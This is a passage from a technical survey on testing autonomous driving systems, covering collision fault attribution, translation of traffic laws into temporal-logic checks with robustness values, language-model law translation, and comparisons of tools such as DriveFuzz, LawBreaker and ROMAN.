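The two-stage search and AV-Fuzzer found almost the same number of collisions, but the two-stage search found more types. The last two rows suggest that both the search for conflicts and the targeted changes contribute to this variety. On a full city map, the two-stage search found an average of 13 types, compared with 11 for Legend, a tool that starts from real accident reports. People sorted the collisions into types by watching them, so small differences like this one are somewhat uncertain.

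Foresee, the tool in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, starts from runs in which a collision oracle found no crash. It searches them for moments when another road user came close to the tested car's path or might have crossed it after a slight change. It cuts out a few seconds around each risky moment and replays that segment in four variants, giving the nearest vehicle a different model or a random steering angle.

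The study ran 34,416 of these short simulations on two learned driving systems, InterFuser and Transfuser. With ten-second clips and up to four risky moments per run, Foresee found an average of 122 collisions, compared with 53 for moments chosen at random and 88 for SelfOracle, which flags unfamiliar camera images. Many accepted runs had evidently been close to failure. On InterFuser only, the team also ran an exhaustive search that tried every second of every run. It found 233 collisions in 66.5 hours, while Foresee found 94 on that system in 6.4 hours.

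Those near misses were hard to recognise from the usual measures of time to collision, distance and relative speed. The team trained a classifier on these measures to predict which encounters would lead to a collision after a small change. Between 59% and 88% of its warnings were wrong, depending on the scenario. In one scenario, collisions occurred even when the original time to collision was above 30 seconds.

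The totals don't show who was at fault in each collision. Sideways collisions were the most common type, and a vehicle given a random steering angle may have swerved into the tested car.

### Tests that no car could pass

AV-Fuzzer is meant to count only collisions for which the tested car was to blame, because it followed too closely or failed to give way. But a manual review of a separate set of 192 collisions from the tool attributed 151 to the other vehicles. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* collects this and similar results. Other vehicles caused 10 of 31 collisions found by DriveFuzz and 25 of 104 on the CARLA Leaderboard, a public ranking of driving systems. In one experiment with randomly placed vehicles that never changed speed, those vehicles caused all 1,109 collisions.

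*AETHER* (2026) ran the same scenes with replayed traffic, which follows a recording whatever the tested car does, and with traffic that reacts to the car. Under replay, the tested car was not at fault in 200 vehicle collisions, 98% of which were rear-end collisions. It had braked hard just beforehand in only 6% of them, so hard braking was rarely the cause. With reactive traffic, collisions that were not the tested car's fault fell by about 28 per 100 runs, while the change in at-fault collisions was too small to distinguish from zero.

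*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* argues that many test methods therefore reject cars unfairly. Every car has limits on how hard it can brake and accelerate, and its designers assume that other drivers obey traffic law. A test method should generate only situations that the car can handle safely under these conditions. Most methods don't check this. They make the traffic more and more dangerous, but a low time to collision doesn't show whether a safe response still exists. *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) likewise requires every test to begin in a state from which at least one safe course of action is available.

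Working out whether such a course exists can be as difficult as designing a driving system. The 2025 paper therefore recommends short tests in which the tested car must give way and everyone else obeys the law. In the merging example, the tester can calculate how close the approaching vehicle can be while still allowing a safe merge, and test just short of that limit. If the tested car collides, it is clearly at fault.

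Testing only in lawful traffic can miss some failures. Real drivers run stop signs and cut in, and a car that handles lawful traffic perfectly may still be poor at avoiding other people's mistakes. The paper deliberately limits itself to normal operating conditions, so it doesn't claim to cover these cases. A tester who wants to include them needs some way of judging each collision afterwards.

### Could the car have avoided it, and was it to blame?

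*ReactBench-AD* (2026) places an object in a car's path and treats a collision as unavoidable if constant braking of up to 8 m/s² could not have prevented it. Collisions were unavoidable only when the object was half a second ahead, in 22% of those samples in one dataset and 28% in another.

Ghazal and colleagues also consider swerving. They count a collision as avoidable if, at any sampled moment in the last two seconds, the car had at least 5 metres of space to the side or more clear road ahead than

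v²/(2 × 6.5) + 1.5 metres.

At 20 m/s, this distance is about 32 metres. By this rule, 40% of their tool's collisions were avoidable in one set-up, and 80% were avoidable in another where the tested car followed a different speed policy. They chose the thresholds themselves and call the result weak evidence of a correctable fault. The formula omits the car's reaction time, and two seconds may be too short to reveal a mistake made earlier.

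Xiao and colleagues replay each collision, replacing the tested system with a model of a careful and competent driver, a standard taken from a United Nations regulation. The other vehicle repeats its movements exactly. If the model avoids the collision, they attribute the collision to the tested system. By this test, the tested system was responsible for only 7.3% of the collisions generated by an earlier tool, STRIVE, compared with 44.8% for another, SafeSim, and 88.7% for their own tool, CARS. They designed CARS to produce attributable collisions, so its higher figure is expected, but the STRIVE figure shows that a collision count can reveal little about the tested system.

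The verdict also depends on the model driver. Two alternative models avoided 79.7% and 97.1% of the collisions for CARS. All three models avoided the same 73.8% of collisions and failed to avoid another 2.2%, so they disagreed on about a quarter. The models can only brake, and the main model's share fell to 57.5% on roundabouts, where steering matters more.

Other testers assign fault by the type of contact. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) uses rules based on nuPlan, a driving benchmark. The tested car is at fault if it drives into something ahead of it, but not if it is stationary. If another vehicle hits it from behind or from the side, it is at fault only if it was changing lanes. It is always at fault for contact with a pedestrian or cyclist. These rules are quick to apply, but they don't account for whether the car had any chance to stop. Taken literally, the rule for pedestrians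 and cyclists also means that a parked car would be at fault if a cyclist rode into it.

These methods can give different verdicts on the same collision. In one of AV-Fuzzer's cases, a vehicle overtook Apollo, squeezed in front of it and slowed down, and Apollo braked too late and hit it from behind. Under the contact rules, Apollo is at fault because it drove into something ahead. Under a braking calculation that starts when the other vehicle cuts in, Apollo may not be at fault, since it no longer had enough room to stop. Li and colleagues blame Apollo for not slowing down earlier, because a human driver would usually have seen the manoeuvre coming and slowed down before it began.

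## How is a driving rule turned into a check that a computer can run?

A rule check rejects a run when the car breaks a stated domain rule, whether or not it hits anything. Traffic law is the obvious source of such rules, and a program can check parts of it almost as written. For example, Chinese regulations set a top speed of 120 km/h on expressways, which a program can compare with the car's speed. But legislators wrote most traffic law for people, who can act on phrases such as "a safe distance" without a number.

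Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Road Traffic Law Adaptive Decision-making for Self-Driving Vehicles*, translate a clause in three steps. They first split it into a condition p, which triggers the rule, and a requirement q. They then write the two as a formula,

always (p ⇒ q),

which means that q must hold whenever p holds. Finally, they choose numbers for any vague terms. To run the check, a tester also has to define each term as a signal that a program can measure, and then evaluate the formula on the trace of a run.

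One example is the rule that vehicles must not proceed when the light for their lane is red. Here p is "there is a light for the car's lane and it is red", and q is "the car does not cross the stop line". Even a rule this simple is easy to get wrong. The paper swaps the usual symbols for "and" and "or", so a program that read the formula in the conventional way would apply the rule whenever there was a light for the lane or the light was red. It would then reject a car for crossing the line on green.

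### Formulas about time

Signal temporal logic is a formal language for statements about how measured quantities change over time. Its smallest parts are comparisons such as speed < 50, which a tester can combine with "and", "or" and "not". Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024), in *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*, use it to estimate how often a simulated car breaks traffic rules when changing lanes. Three operators deal with time:

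- "Always A" requires A to hold at every moment in a given interval.
- "Eventually A" requires A to hold at least once in the interval.
- "A until B" requires A to hold up to and including some moment in the interval when B is true.

There are also versions of "always" and "eventually" that look back into the past.

Besides a verdict of true or false, a formula has a robustness value, a number saying by how much a trace satisfies (positive) or violates (negative) the rule. A value near zero means a borderline case. For the comparison speed < 50 at a single moment, the value is 50 − speed. For "always", it is the lowest value in the interval, because one bad moment is enough to break the rule. With a speed limit L, this gives

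ρ = min over t of (L − speed(t)).

A car that peaks at 47 km/h in a 50 km/h zone gets +3, however slowly it drove the rest of the way. A peak of 58 km/h gives −8. "Eventually" takes the highest value instead, because one good moment is enough. "And" takes the lower of two values, "or" takes the higher, and "not" reverses the sign. The value for "until" combines these operations:

ρ(A until B) = max over t′ of min(ρ(B, t′), min over t″ ≤ t′ of ρ(A, t″)).

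For each moment t′, this compares how well B holds at t′ with how well A has held at its weakest point so far, and takes the worse of the two. It then takes the best of these values.

When a rule joins two conditions with "and", its robustness value is the smaller of their two margins, even if the margins are in different units. Suppose a rule requires a speed below 50 km/h and a gap of more than 10 metres. A car at 47 km/h with a gap of 12 metres has margins of 3 and 2, so its robustness value is 2. If the tester measures the gap in centimetres, the second margin becomes 200 and the robustness value becomes 3. The verdict stays the same because changing units never changes a margin's sign, but a search that ranks runs by robustness may rank them differently.

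In *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025) consider this margin useful for vague duties such as keeping a "sufficient" distance. It can show that one car fell short by half a metre and another by 20 metres. But a tester can calculate it only after deciding what distance is sufficient.

### A stop sign, worked through

Imagine a car that approaches a stop sign, slows to 6 km/h, speeds up again and crosses the line. A first attempt at the rule might be

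always (stop sign ahead ⇒ eventually, within 4 seconds, speed < 0.5 km/h).

This version rejects some correct stops. A car that stops half a metre before the line and then pulls away still has the sign ahead of it for an instant. At that instant, the formula requires it to stop again within the next four seconds. Looking backwards avoids the problem:

always (car crosses the line ⇒ at some point in the previous 4 seconds, speed < 0.5 km/h).

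The requirement now applies only at the moment of crossing. Its robustness value is the highest value of 0.5 − speed in the four seconds before crossing. The table gives the car's speed each second and the margin under two definitions of "stopped".

| Time (s) | Speed (km/h) | Margin if "stopped" means below 0.5 km/h | Margin if "stopped" means below 8 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | −29.5 | −22 |
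| 1 | 21 | −20.5 | −13 |
| 2 | 12 | −11.5 | −4 |
| 3 | 6 | −5.5 | +2 |
| 4 (crosses the line) | 9 | −8.5 | −1 |

The car fails with a threshold of 0.5 km/h, which gives a highest margin of −5.5, but the same run passes with a threshold of 8 km/h, which gives +2. The verdict depends only on the threshold, which the law doesn't set. The British Highway Code, which *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) translates into logic, requires drivers to "stop behind the line" but does not specify a speed that counts as stopped.

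Reasonable definitions of a stop differ, though few people would call 8 km/h a stop. *Argus* (2025) reports a violation if the car's speed stays above 0.1 the whole time it is in the sign's zone. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) requires the car to stop for one second. A car that drops to 0.3 km/h for a tenth of a second passes the check in the worked example but would fail one that required a full second at that speed. The four-second window is also a choice, and a car in a queue may have made its only stop before the window starts.

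The choice of logic can also matter. The 2021 paper describes the British rule as requiring the car to stop until there is a safe gap. It writes the rule in linear temporal logic, which is older than signal temporal logic but related to it, and works with true-or-false statements. In that logic, "A until B" is satisfied immediately if B is already true. A literal translation would therefore let a car drive through an empty junction without stopping, because the gap is safe from the start, although the Highway Code still requires it to stop. Innes and Ramamoorthy define "until" so that A must still hold when B becomes true, which means the car would have to stand still for at least an instant.

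### Where the numbers come from

In *No driver, No Regulation?*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) found that 25 of the 49 articles in the relevant chapter of China's regulations concern how people drive motor vehicles, and they split these articles into more than 90 detailed clauses. Some clauses contain the numbers a check needs. For example, a car travelling faster than 100 km/h on a Chinese expressway must stay at least 100 metres behind the vehicle in front. Other clauses are vague, and one recurring phrase, "not hinder", has no further definition.

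The team took some of the missing numbers from recordings of Chinese drivers. Under the law, a car changing lanes must not affect the vehicles already in the new lane. To turn this into a distance, the team measured how hard the following driver braked when another car moved in. At distances of 14 to 20 metres, most followers slowed by less than 0.35 m/s², so the team set the minimum distance at 14 metres. They also allowed a car 6 seconds on the lane line, because 99.92% of lane changes took less time than that, and set the minimum time to collision at 2.3 seconds.

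These thresholds are based on evidence, but they describe what drivers usually do, which may differ from what the law requires. If most drivers cut in too closely, a threshold based on their behaviour will accept that. The recordings also included congested roads, where traffic is slower. A car covers a 14-metre gap in 1.7 seconds at 30 km/h but in less than half a second at 110 km/h. The time-to-collision threshold doesn't catch a short gap if both cars are travelling at the same speed.

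Liu and colleagues also let experts set the thresholds. Manas and colleagues describe an approach in which legal experts check that the formal rules match the law's intent and that any added thresholds are legally defensible. Their review would make a threshold easier to defend, though two experts could still choose different values.

A check can give odd results even when its threshold comes straight from the law. Chinese expressways have minimum speeds, up to 110 km/h in the left-hand lane where there are three or more lanes. When Yu and colleagues ran their check on a congested stretch, it reported many violations by drivers who could hardly have gone faster.

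Translating a rule into a formula can also change its meaning when no numbers are involved. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) translates the requirement "never cause a collision in traffic" into a formula for "never be in a collision in traffic". A parked car that another driver hits satisfies the original requirement but violates the formula. The formula is easier to check because it doesn't require deciding who was to blame.

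### LawBreaker's language for traffic law

*LawBreaker* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2022) presents a language for traffic laws that is based on signal temporal logic and describes the road from the driver's point of view. With an earlier tool, AVUnit, a tester had to identify individual traffic lights and vehicles on a particular map and rewrite the rule for each new scenario. In LawBreaker, the variable trafficLightAhead means whichever light the car is facing, so the same rule works on any map.

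Other variables give the car's speed, the speed limit, the weather, whether there is a stop sign within a certain distance, and whether a vehicle or pedestrian with priority is ahead. A tester combines them using "always", "eventually", "until" and "next", which refers to the following time step. The rule for giving way at a junction without traffic lights reads roughly as follows:

always (no traffic light and junction within 0.5 ⇒ eventually, within 2 time steps, (speed < 0.5 until no priority vehicle ahead)).

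A car can break a rule in several ways. For example, a run violates always ((a or b) ⇒ c) if a is true without c, or if b is true without c. LawBreaker lists these violations for every law and searches for a test that produces each one. The search tries to maximize the robustness of the violation, which has the opposite sign from the robustness of the law. If a car reaches 85 km/h under a limit of 80, the law "always speed < 80" has a robustness of −5, and the violation "eventually speed > 80" has a robustness of +5.

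Sun and colleagues applied the language to 60 rules in China's traffic regulations. They could express 57, but could test only 24 in their simulator. The three they could not express were too vague. One requires drivers to obey the instructions of ferry staff, and the other two concern mountain roads. Most of the untested rules needed something that the simulator lacked, such as railway crossings or traffic lights with arrows. Another untested rule requires the doors to be closed while the car is moving, but the driving system had no sensor for this. They could not test any of the 12 highway rules.

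A formula can express a rule without capturing its full meaning. Under one of the 57 rules, drivers at a flashing yellow light should pass "after confirming safety". Sun and colleagues call this clause ambiguous and let users adapt the formula. For a steady yellow light, their formula requires the car to stop within three time steps if it has not yet reached the stop line and is within 3.5 units of it. The condition does not include speed, so the requirement is the same at 10 km/h as at 60 km/h.

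The team also translated Singapore's traffic laws. Because driving on the left changes who has priority, the priority variables have a setting for which side the driver sits on. *FIXDRIVE* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) later reused both sets of laws in a tool that tries to correct a car's driving strategy after a violation.

### When permission becomes a duty

Article 38 of the Chinese regulations, which covers traffic lights, permits vehicles to go on green, to continue on yellow if they have already crossed the stop line, and to turn right on red if they don't hinder other traffic or pedestrians.

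LawBreaker turns all three into duties. If the way is clear, the car must exceed 0.5 km/h within two time steps. Sun and colleagues say this is their interpretation and note that the law doesn't specify how quickly a car should move off. They describe a car that fails to move as driving less efficiently than it legally could.

Chi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ROMAN*, another tool for finding traffic violations, use the right-turn rule to show how a law becomes a formula. They quote the clause as saying that right-turning vehicles "are permitted to proceed" on red, and credit the translation to LawBreaker. In words, their formula is:

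(red light, turning right, nobody with priority ahead, and stop line or junction near) ⇒ eventually, speed > a set value.

This requires the car to move. The explanation makes the same shift from permission to requirement in one sentence, where the action first "could be executed" and then the vehicle "must accelerate". If a cautious car waits for green and the set value is 0.5 km/h, as in LawBreaker, the robustness value is −0.5. The check then reports a violation, which is a false alarm because the clause allows the car to wait.

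The formula and the explanation also differ in smaller ways. Chi and colleagues list as a condition that the car has stopped before the line, but the formula requires only that the line is within a certain distance. They use the same symbol, "length", for this distance and for the time window of "eventually".

Other laws have the same problem. Chi and colleagues list the laws for which their tool found violations and two competing tools did not, including "Vehicles past the stop line may proceed on yellow." This law gives permission, so a driver who does not proceed has not broken it. A car that stops in the middle of a junction may well be driving badly, but the check should then cite a rule against blocking the junction. Chi and colleagues note that most of the listed laws specify when a vehicle is allowed to move. They discuss computing time, the quality of the legal documents and rare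 cases as limitations of the study, but not this problem.

Yu and colleagues interpret the same article differently. In their version, only red and yellow lights restrict vehicles, so a car that waits at green doesn't break the traffic-light rule. A permission can then appear as an exception to a ban:

always (red light and not (turning right and way clear) ⇒ car does not cross the line).

This accepts both a car that turns and a car that waits. *Pointwise-in-Time Explanation for Linear Temporal Logic Rules* (2023) uses a different rule for turning right on red. The car must stay stopped until the light is green, or until the light is red and the way ahead is clear. After that, it may go or stay.

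Testers still need to check that the car makes progress, but if they count a lack of progress as breaking the law, they will report too many illegal runs.

### What the check needs to know about the road

A formula may contain a simple term such as "pedestrian with priority ahead", but a program has to calculate whether it is true. LawBreaker calculates the area in front of the car from its position and direction. It then checks whether anyone is in that area and uses their distance from a crosswalk to estimate whether they are likely to cross. A pedestrian on a crosswalk counts as ahead only within five metres of the car. At 30 km/h, a car covers five metres in 0.6 seconds, so the term may become true too late for the car to stop.

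Checking vehicle priority requires a detailed map. The check by Yu and colleagues uses the lanes, stop lines and crosswalks at each junction, and the state of the traffic lights. For every path through the junction, the program finds the paths that cross it and have priority. It marks an area on each of those paths and a point where the tested car must wait. If a vehicle with priority is in the marked area, the tested car must not pass that point.

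The team also had to choose how closely a car should follow its expected path through the junction. They drew each path as a circular arc with no extra tolerance. Violations of this rule were relatively common, and the team suggests that later work could define a better range.

Some rules depend on what the driver intends to do. A car moving to the left may be changing lanes or starting to overtake, and different rules apply to each. A check that runs inside the car can get this intention from the planning software. The recordings did not include it, so Yu and colleagues inferred it. They treated a sideways speed above 0.25 m/s as a lane change, or as overtaking if there was also a slower vehicle ahead with a time to collision of less than 20 seconds.

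The source of the data also affects which faults a check can catch. When Sun and colleagues tested Apollo, its perception software was still under development, so they gave it the true positions of obstacles from the simulator. Their rule checks used the same information. This was a reasonable way to test planning, but it could not reveal perception errors. If the car and the check both relied on a detector that missed a pedestrian, the car could fail to give way without the check reporting a violation.

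Innes and Ramamoorthy give their simulated car positions with realistic sensor errors, but they run the rule check on the true positions. The check can therefore detect when the car breaks a rule because it misjudged where an obstacle is. True positions are not available on a real road, so a check inside the car has to rely largely on the car's own perception.

### Translating laws with language models

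Translating traffic laws by hand is slow, and the laws vary by country and change over time, so researchers have tried using large language models. A model can easily produce a formula with correct syntax, but the formula can still have the wrong meaning, as *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) points out. The paper defines accuracy as the probability that the translation is logically equivalent to the formula the user intended.

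Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, tested GPT-4.1 on 20 rules about solid white lines, taken from German court decisions. The model translated them into Prolog, a programming language based on logical rules, and human experts judged the results. They compared three methods:

| Method | Correct translations |
|---|---|
| Ordinary wording, with 19 worked examples | 12 of 20 (60%) |
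| Simplified, more regular English, with 19 worked examples | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Ordinary wording, with step-by-step instructions and no examples | 15 of 20 (75%) |

*Results from Zin and colleagues.*

In the most successful method, the model first identified who may or may not do what, then described the traffic scene, and then wrote the code. It succeeded on only three more rules than the first method, so a different set of 20 rules could easily give another result.

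Some of the mistakes would be hard to notice in a working check. In a rule about a lane for traffic going straight ahead or turning left, the first method replaced "or" with "and". All three methods failed on a rule against starting to overtake where the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line. They did not represent the link between the narrow lane and the ban. The model also tended to turn instructions such as "stop until the light turns green" into permanent bans, partly because Prolog has no built-in operators for time.

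Before a system can translate a law into a check, it has to work out when the law applies. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (Jian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this step on 310 provisions of Chinese traffic law. For each provision, a language model had to choose the relevant tags, such as "T-intersection", from a list of 227. Without extra training, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, found 96% of the correct tags, but only 19% of the tags it chose were correct. When a provision mentioned traffic lights, the model often chose tags for junctions or crosswalks that the provision didn't refer to.

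The team then trained a short set of hints for each tag. The model still found 95% of the correct tags, and the share of the tags it chose that were correct rose to 76%. The method's F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines these two measures, was 0.80, compared with 0.51 for the best alternative.

Jian and colleagues also had the model write out what the car must and must not do in each situation. They report accuracy gains of 36.9% for duties and 38.2% for bans, but they measured accuracy by comparing the wording and general meaning of the model's text with a reference answer. The simplest of their three measures counts shared words. If the reference is "the vehicle must not overtake" and the model writes "the vehicle must overtake", the score is 0.89 out of 1, although the meaning is reversed. Scoring duties and bans separately reduces this risk, but the scores don't show whether a check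 based on the text would give the right verdicts.

Strict comparison with an expert's formula can also reject reasonable translations of an ambiguous sentence. *LTLGuard* (2026) describes how the developers of nl2spec, an earlier translation tool, counted a result as correct only if it matched the meaning the expert had in mind, even if the sentence had other plausible readings. For traffic law, this can penalise a model for choosing an interpretation that a court might accept.

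GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-8B both date from 2025 and are far behind the best models of late 2026, so these results probably understate what language models can now do. Better models should make fewer mistakes with "and" and "or", but missing thresholds are harder to fix. When a rule mentioned a safe distance, GPT-4.1 often created a term called "safe_distance" without defining it in metres. A better model could suggest a sensible number, but the law itself doesn't specify one.

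## What do rule checks find that crash and collision checks miss?

Many experiments combine rule checks with progress checks, which reject a run if the car stands still for too long or doesn't finish its journey. How much these checks add to a collision check varies widely. The share of bugs that never caused a collision was a fifth in one experiment and almost three quarters in another.

### Faults that never caused a collision

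*DriveFuzz* tested Autoware and the Behavior Agent, a driving program supplied with the CARLA simulator. It counted a run as a failure if the vehicle collided with something, broke a traffic rule (mainly by speeding, leaving the lane or running a red light), or stood still for 60 seconds without good reason. The tool started with 40 routes and added vehicles, pedestrians, slippery patches and bad weather, which it varied from run to run. Runs averaged 150 seconds, so a week on four parallel simulators allowed about 16,000 of them. The tool found 17 new bugs in Autoware, 13 in the Behavior Agent and 3 in CARLA.

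The study lists every kind of misbehaviour each bug caused. Of the 30 bugs in the two driving systems, 24 caused a collision in at least some runs and six never did. For example, Autoware failed to act on speed signs, and the Behavior Agent did not slow down in time for a lower speed limit. The Behavior Agent also treated stop signs as red lights and waited forever for a green light. A check for software crashes would probably have found none of the 30, because the study lists no software crashes and attributes 22 of the bugs to faulty logic, 6 to missing features and 2 to bad settings.

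A rule check can also expose a bug sooner than a collision check. Every bug that made a car leave its lane also caused a collision in other runs. A tester with only a collision check would have had to wait for a run in which something was in the car's way.

Sun and colleagues used LawBreaker to test two versions of Apollo against 24 Chinese traffic laws. Apollo broke 14 of them. For 10 of the 14, at least one run that broke the law also included an accident, though the violation did not necessarily cause it. A collision oracle would have missed violations of the other four, which were a speed rule, a traffic-light rule and the rules on left and right turn signals.

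The tool also produced 173 tests that ended in accidents, 77 with Apollo 5.0 and 96 with Apollo 6.0. The team ran four searches of 420 tests for each version in each of three road scenarios, so fewer than 2% of the 10,080 tests ended in an accident. Sun and colleagues do not report how many of the other tests broke a law. They attribute version 6.0's worse record to a deep-learning model that makes its driving decisions and drives more aggressively than the hand-written program in version 5.0.

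*SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested the planning component of Apollo 7.0 without checking any traffic laws. Its oracles detected collisions, cars that stopped moving, and failed missions, such as not reaching the destination or not stopping in an emergency. The tests combined different manoeuvres by one other vehicle with 30 switches between situations that the researchers found in the planner's code, such as from following a lane to handling a stop sign. Of 20,635 runs, 520 failed, which the researchers traced to 15 root causes. Only four causes led to collisions, and they account for 113 of the failed runs, so at least 407 failures (78%) involved no collision.

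| How the fault appeared | DriveFuzz: 30 bugs | LawBreaker: 14 broken laws | SafePlanner: 15 root causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision in at least some runs | 24 | 10 | 4 |
| Traffic violation, never a collision | 2 | 4 | not checked |
| Stuck or failed mission, never a collision | 4 | not checked | 11 |

Counts derived from the result tables in *DriveFuzz* and those of Sun and colleagues and Kim and colleagues.

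The columns count different things, so their totals cannot be compared. The proportions differ partly because the two studies used different tests. DriveFuzz could surround the car with reckless drivers and put slippery patches on the road, so a fault in the software often ended in a collision. Kim and colleagues used one other vehicle and started each run with safe distances and speeds. They also ordered the car to make emergency stops and to pull over, which exposed faults that an ordinary journey would not.

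Progress checks contributed more than traffic rules in both studies that used them. In DriveFuzz, only two of the 30 bugs appeared solely as traffic violations. LawBreaker provides stronger evidence for checking traffic rules, but some of its violations are doubtful because its formulas require the car to move in situations where the law only permits it to.

### Hundreds of violations, a few bugs

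A single bug can make a car break the same rule in hundreds of runs, so the number of violations is a poor guide to the number of bugs. Kim and colleagues grouped their 520 failures by details such as the oracle that rejected the run, the state of the vehicles and Apollo's internal error messages. They then analysed the resulting 156 distinct cases manually and reduced them to the 15 root causes.

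One of those causes accounts for 48 failures. Apollo stops at a stop sign by placing an imaginary wall in front of the car, and only the part of the planner that handles stop signs can remove the wall. Sometimes the car recalculated its route just after its front crossed the stop line. The planner then treated the situation as ordinary lane following, so the wall stayed in place and the car never moved again.

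The most common root cause, not turning at junctions, produced 88 failures. The least common cause, which a developer fixing bugs in order of frequency would leave until last, produced two, both collisions with a stopped vehicle. Apollo reliably detected the vehicle from about 20 metres away and could have stopped within about 6.5 metres, but a step that smooths the car's path for comfort prevented it from braking hard enough.

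Deciding which failures share a cause takes judgement. Kim and colleagues corrected four of the 15 causes, and the failures attributed to them disappeared, which is good evidence for those four groupings. The other 11 depend on the researchers' reading of the logs and code.

Other experiments also found many violations per bug. Huai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Doppelgänger Test Generation for Revealing Bugs in Autonomous Driving Software*, found 123 violations in Apollo and sorted them into eight categories of bug. Their tool, DoppelTest, uses the software under test to drive several cars in the same scenario. As DoppelTest's documentation points out, at least one of these cars must therefore be responsible for any violation. This avoids collisions caused by a badly scripted vehicle, but it means the tests never include a driver that behaves differently from Apollo.

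A single run can also contain many violations. Chi and colleagues used ROMAN to test Apollo 8.0 in CARLA with 81 formulas describing violations of Chinese traffic law. They ran 3,072 scenarios at four types of junction. Scenarios averaged 6.4 to 9.9 violations, depending on the junction, and the maximum was 22.

Some of these violations may overlap. In one LawBreaker test, Apollo hesitated at a yellow light and then crossed on red, breaking both the yellow-light and red-light rules. Two of the ROMAN formulas come from the same article on congestion, so one badly handled queue might break both. The ROMAN averages imply about 25,000 violations in total, but Chi and colleagues did not count distinct bugs or collisions, so their results don't show how many faults Apollo's developers would have to fix.

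### How the robustness value guides the search

A rule check can reveal a fault only if some test leads the car to break the rule. The robustness value helps find such tests by showing which runs came closest to breaking it.

LawBreaker divides its 24 laws into 82 possible violations and starts with 20 random tests. After each test, it calculates the robustness of every violation it has not yet found. If the value is zero or higher, the car has committed that violation, so the tool saves the test and stops checking for that violation. Otherwise, it records which test has come closest to the violation. Like AV-Fuzzer, it then uses a genetic algorithm to build 20 new tests, mostly from those that came close. It repeats this for 20 rounds.

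Suppose the tool is searching for a test in which the car exceeds 80 km/h. In one test, the car is stuck behind a truck and peaks at 55 km/h, so the violation has a robustness of −25. In another, it reaches 74 km/h, which gives −6. The search will tend to build on the second test. If it moves a slow van out of the way and the car reaches 83 km/h, the robustness becomes +3 and the search has succeeded. A collision oracle would have accepted all three runs and given the search no guidance.

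This works best for quantities that change gradually. A turn signal is either on or off, so its value doesn't show how close the car came to not signalling. The search can still work toward other parts of the same violation, such as a lane change.

### Is it the oracle or the search?

A new testing tool often has both a richer oracle and a better search than its predecessors, and either could explain why it finds more faults. To separate the two effects, a tester would run a simple search and a guided search with a collision oracle, then run both again with a rule oracle. DriveFuzz, LawBreaker and ROMAN each compared different searches under the same oracle, but none tested all four combinations.

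Sun and colleagues compared their guided search with random testing, using the same laws and the same number of tests. Averaged over three scenarios and two versions of Apollo, the guided search found about 23 of the 82 possible violations and random testing found 20. The difference was never more than five violations, and in one scenario it was less than one. Given the rules to recognise violations, random testing found most of what the guided search found, so the oracle seems to have mattered more than the search method in this experiment.

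ROMAN reports a larger effect from the search method. Chi and colleagues gave the same laws to their own tool, to LawBreaker and to ABLE, which learns to generate promising tests. At T-junctions, ROMAN averaged 9.86 violations per scenario, compared with 9.12 for ABLE and 4.90 for LawBreaker. At a junction between a one-way and a two-way road, the averages were much closer, at 7.15 for ROMAN, 7.07 for ABLE and 6.78 for LawBreaker. The headline lead of 56% over LawBreaker applies only to junctions of two-way roads.

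ROMAN trains a neural network on 12,800 scenarios that LawBreaker generated. It multiplies each violation's robustness by a weight, so that serious violations count for more. A language model scores the violation from 0 to 4 for severity and for how often it occurs, and the weight is the product of the two scores divided by 4, so a severity of 4 and an occurrence of 2 give a weight of 2. A second network estimates the resulting score of a new scenario in about 0.01 seconds, whereas a simulation takes 87 seconds. Training took two to four hours per type of junction, while LawBreaker needed none, so the comparison did not give the tools equal computing time.

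*DriveFuzz* instead guides its search with a driving score, which falls whenever the car accelerates or brakes hard, turns sharply, skids or passes close to something. It builds on the runs with the worst scores. The score doesn't include traffic rules, so nothing directs the search towards runs where the car goes through a red light or breaks the speed limit.

In six hours of testing on Autoware, the guided search found an average of 19 misbehaviours and an unguided search found 10. All 19 came from the same three bugs, each of which caused collisions. This experiment does not show that the guidance found more bugs.

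The DriveFuzz paper also compares its tool with AV-Fuzzer, which looks only for collisions between vehicles. Based on a reading of AV-Fuzzer's code, the paper concludes that it would miss 26 of DriveFuzz's 34 bugs (33 new and one already known). The paper attributes this to AV-Fuzzer's narrower oracle and its narrower range of tests, which always use two other vehicles with fixed starting positions. But at least 17 of those 26 bugs caused collisions in DriveFuzz's runs, so a collision oracle that included pedestrians and fixed objects could have caught them, given the right tests. Most of DriveFuzz's advantage therefore comes from covering a wider range of situations and collisions, and little comes from checking traffic rules.

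A test can reveal a missing turn signal only if it makes the car turn and an oracle checks for the signal. A better search for collisions and a new rule about turn signals therefore cannot replace each other.

### When the simulator is at fault

Some violations are caused by bugs in the simulator. In one *DriveFuzz* run, the car drifted off its path in a left turn and hit a building. The logs showed that Autoware had kept steering further left, but CARLA had not applied the commands properly. In another run, the map listed a dead end as an open lane, and the car got stuck behind the gas tanks that blocked the lane. A third simulator bug occasionally produced different results for the same scenario. The oracles reported all three as ordinary misbehaviour, and the team found the causes only by analysing the recordings.

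Different results for the same scenario are a wider problem. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found significant variation when it repeated tests in CARLA with the same starting conditions and events. It recommends measuring how far each road user's path varies between repetitions and checking whether the largest deviation is acceptable. The driving software can add to the variation. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* lists possible causes for a small mobile robot, including changes in the neural network's computing time and delays in messages between programs.

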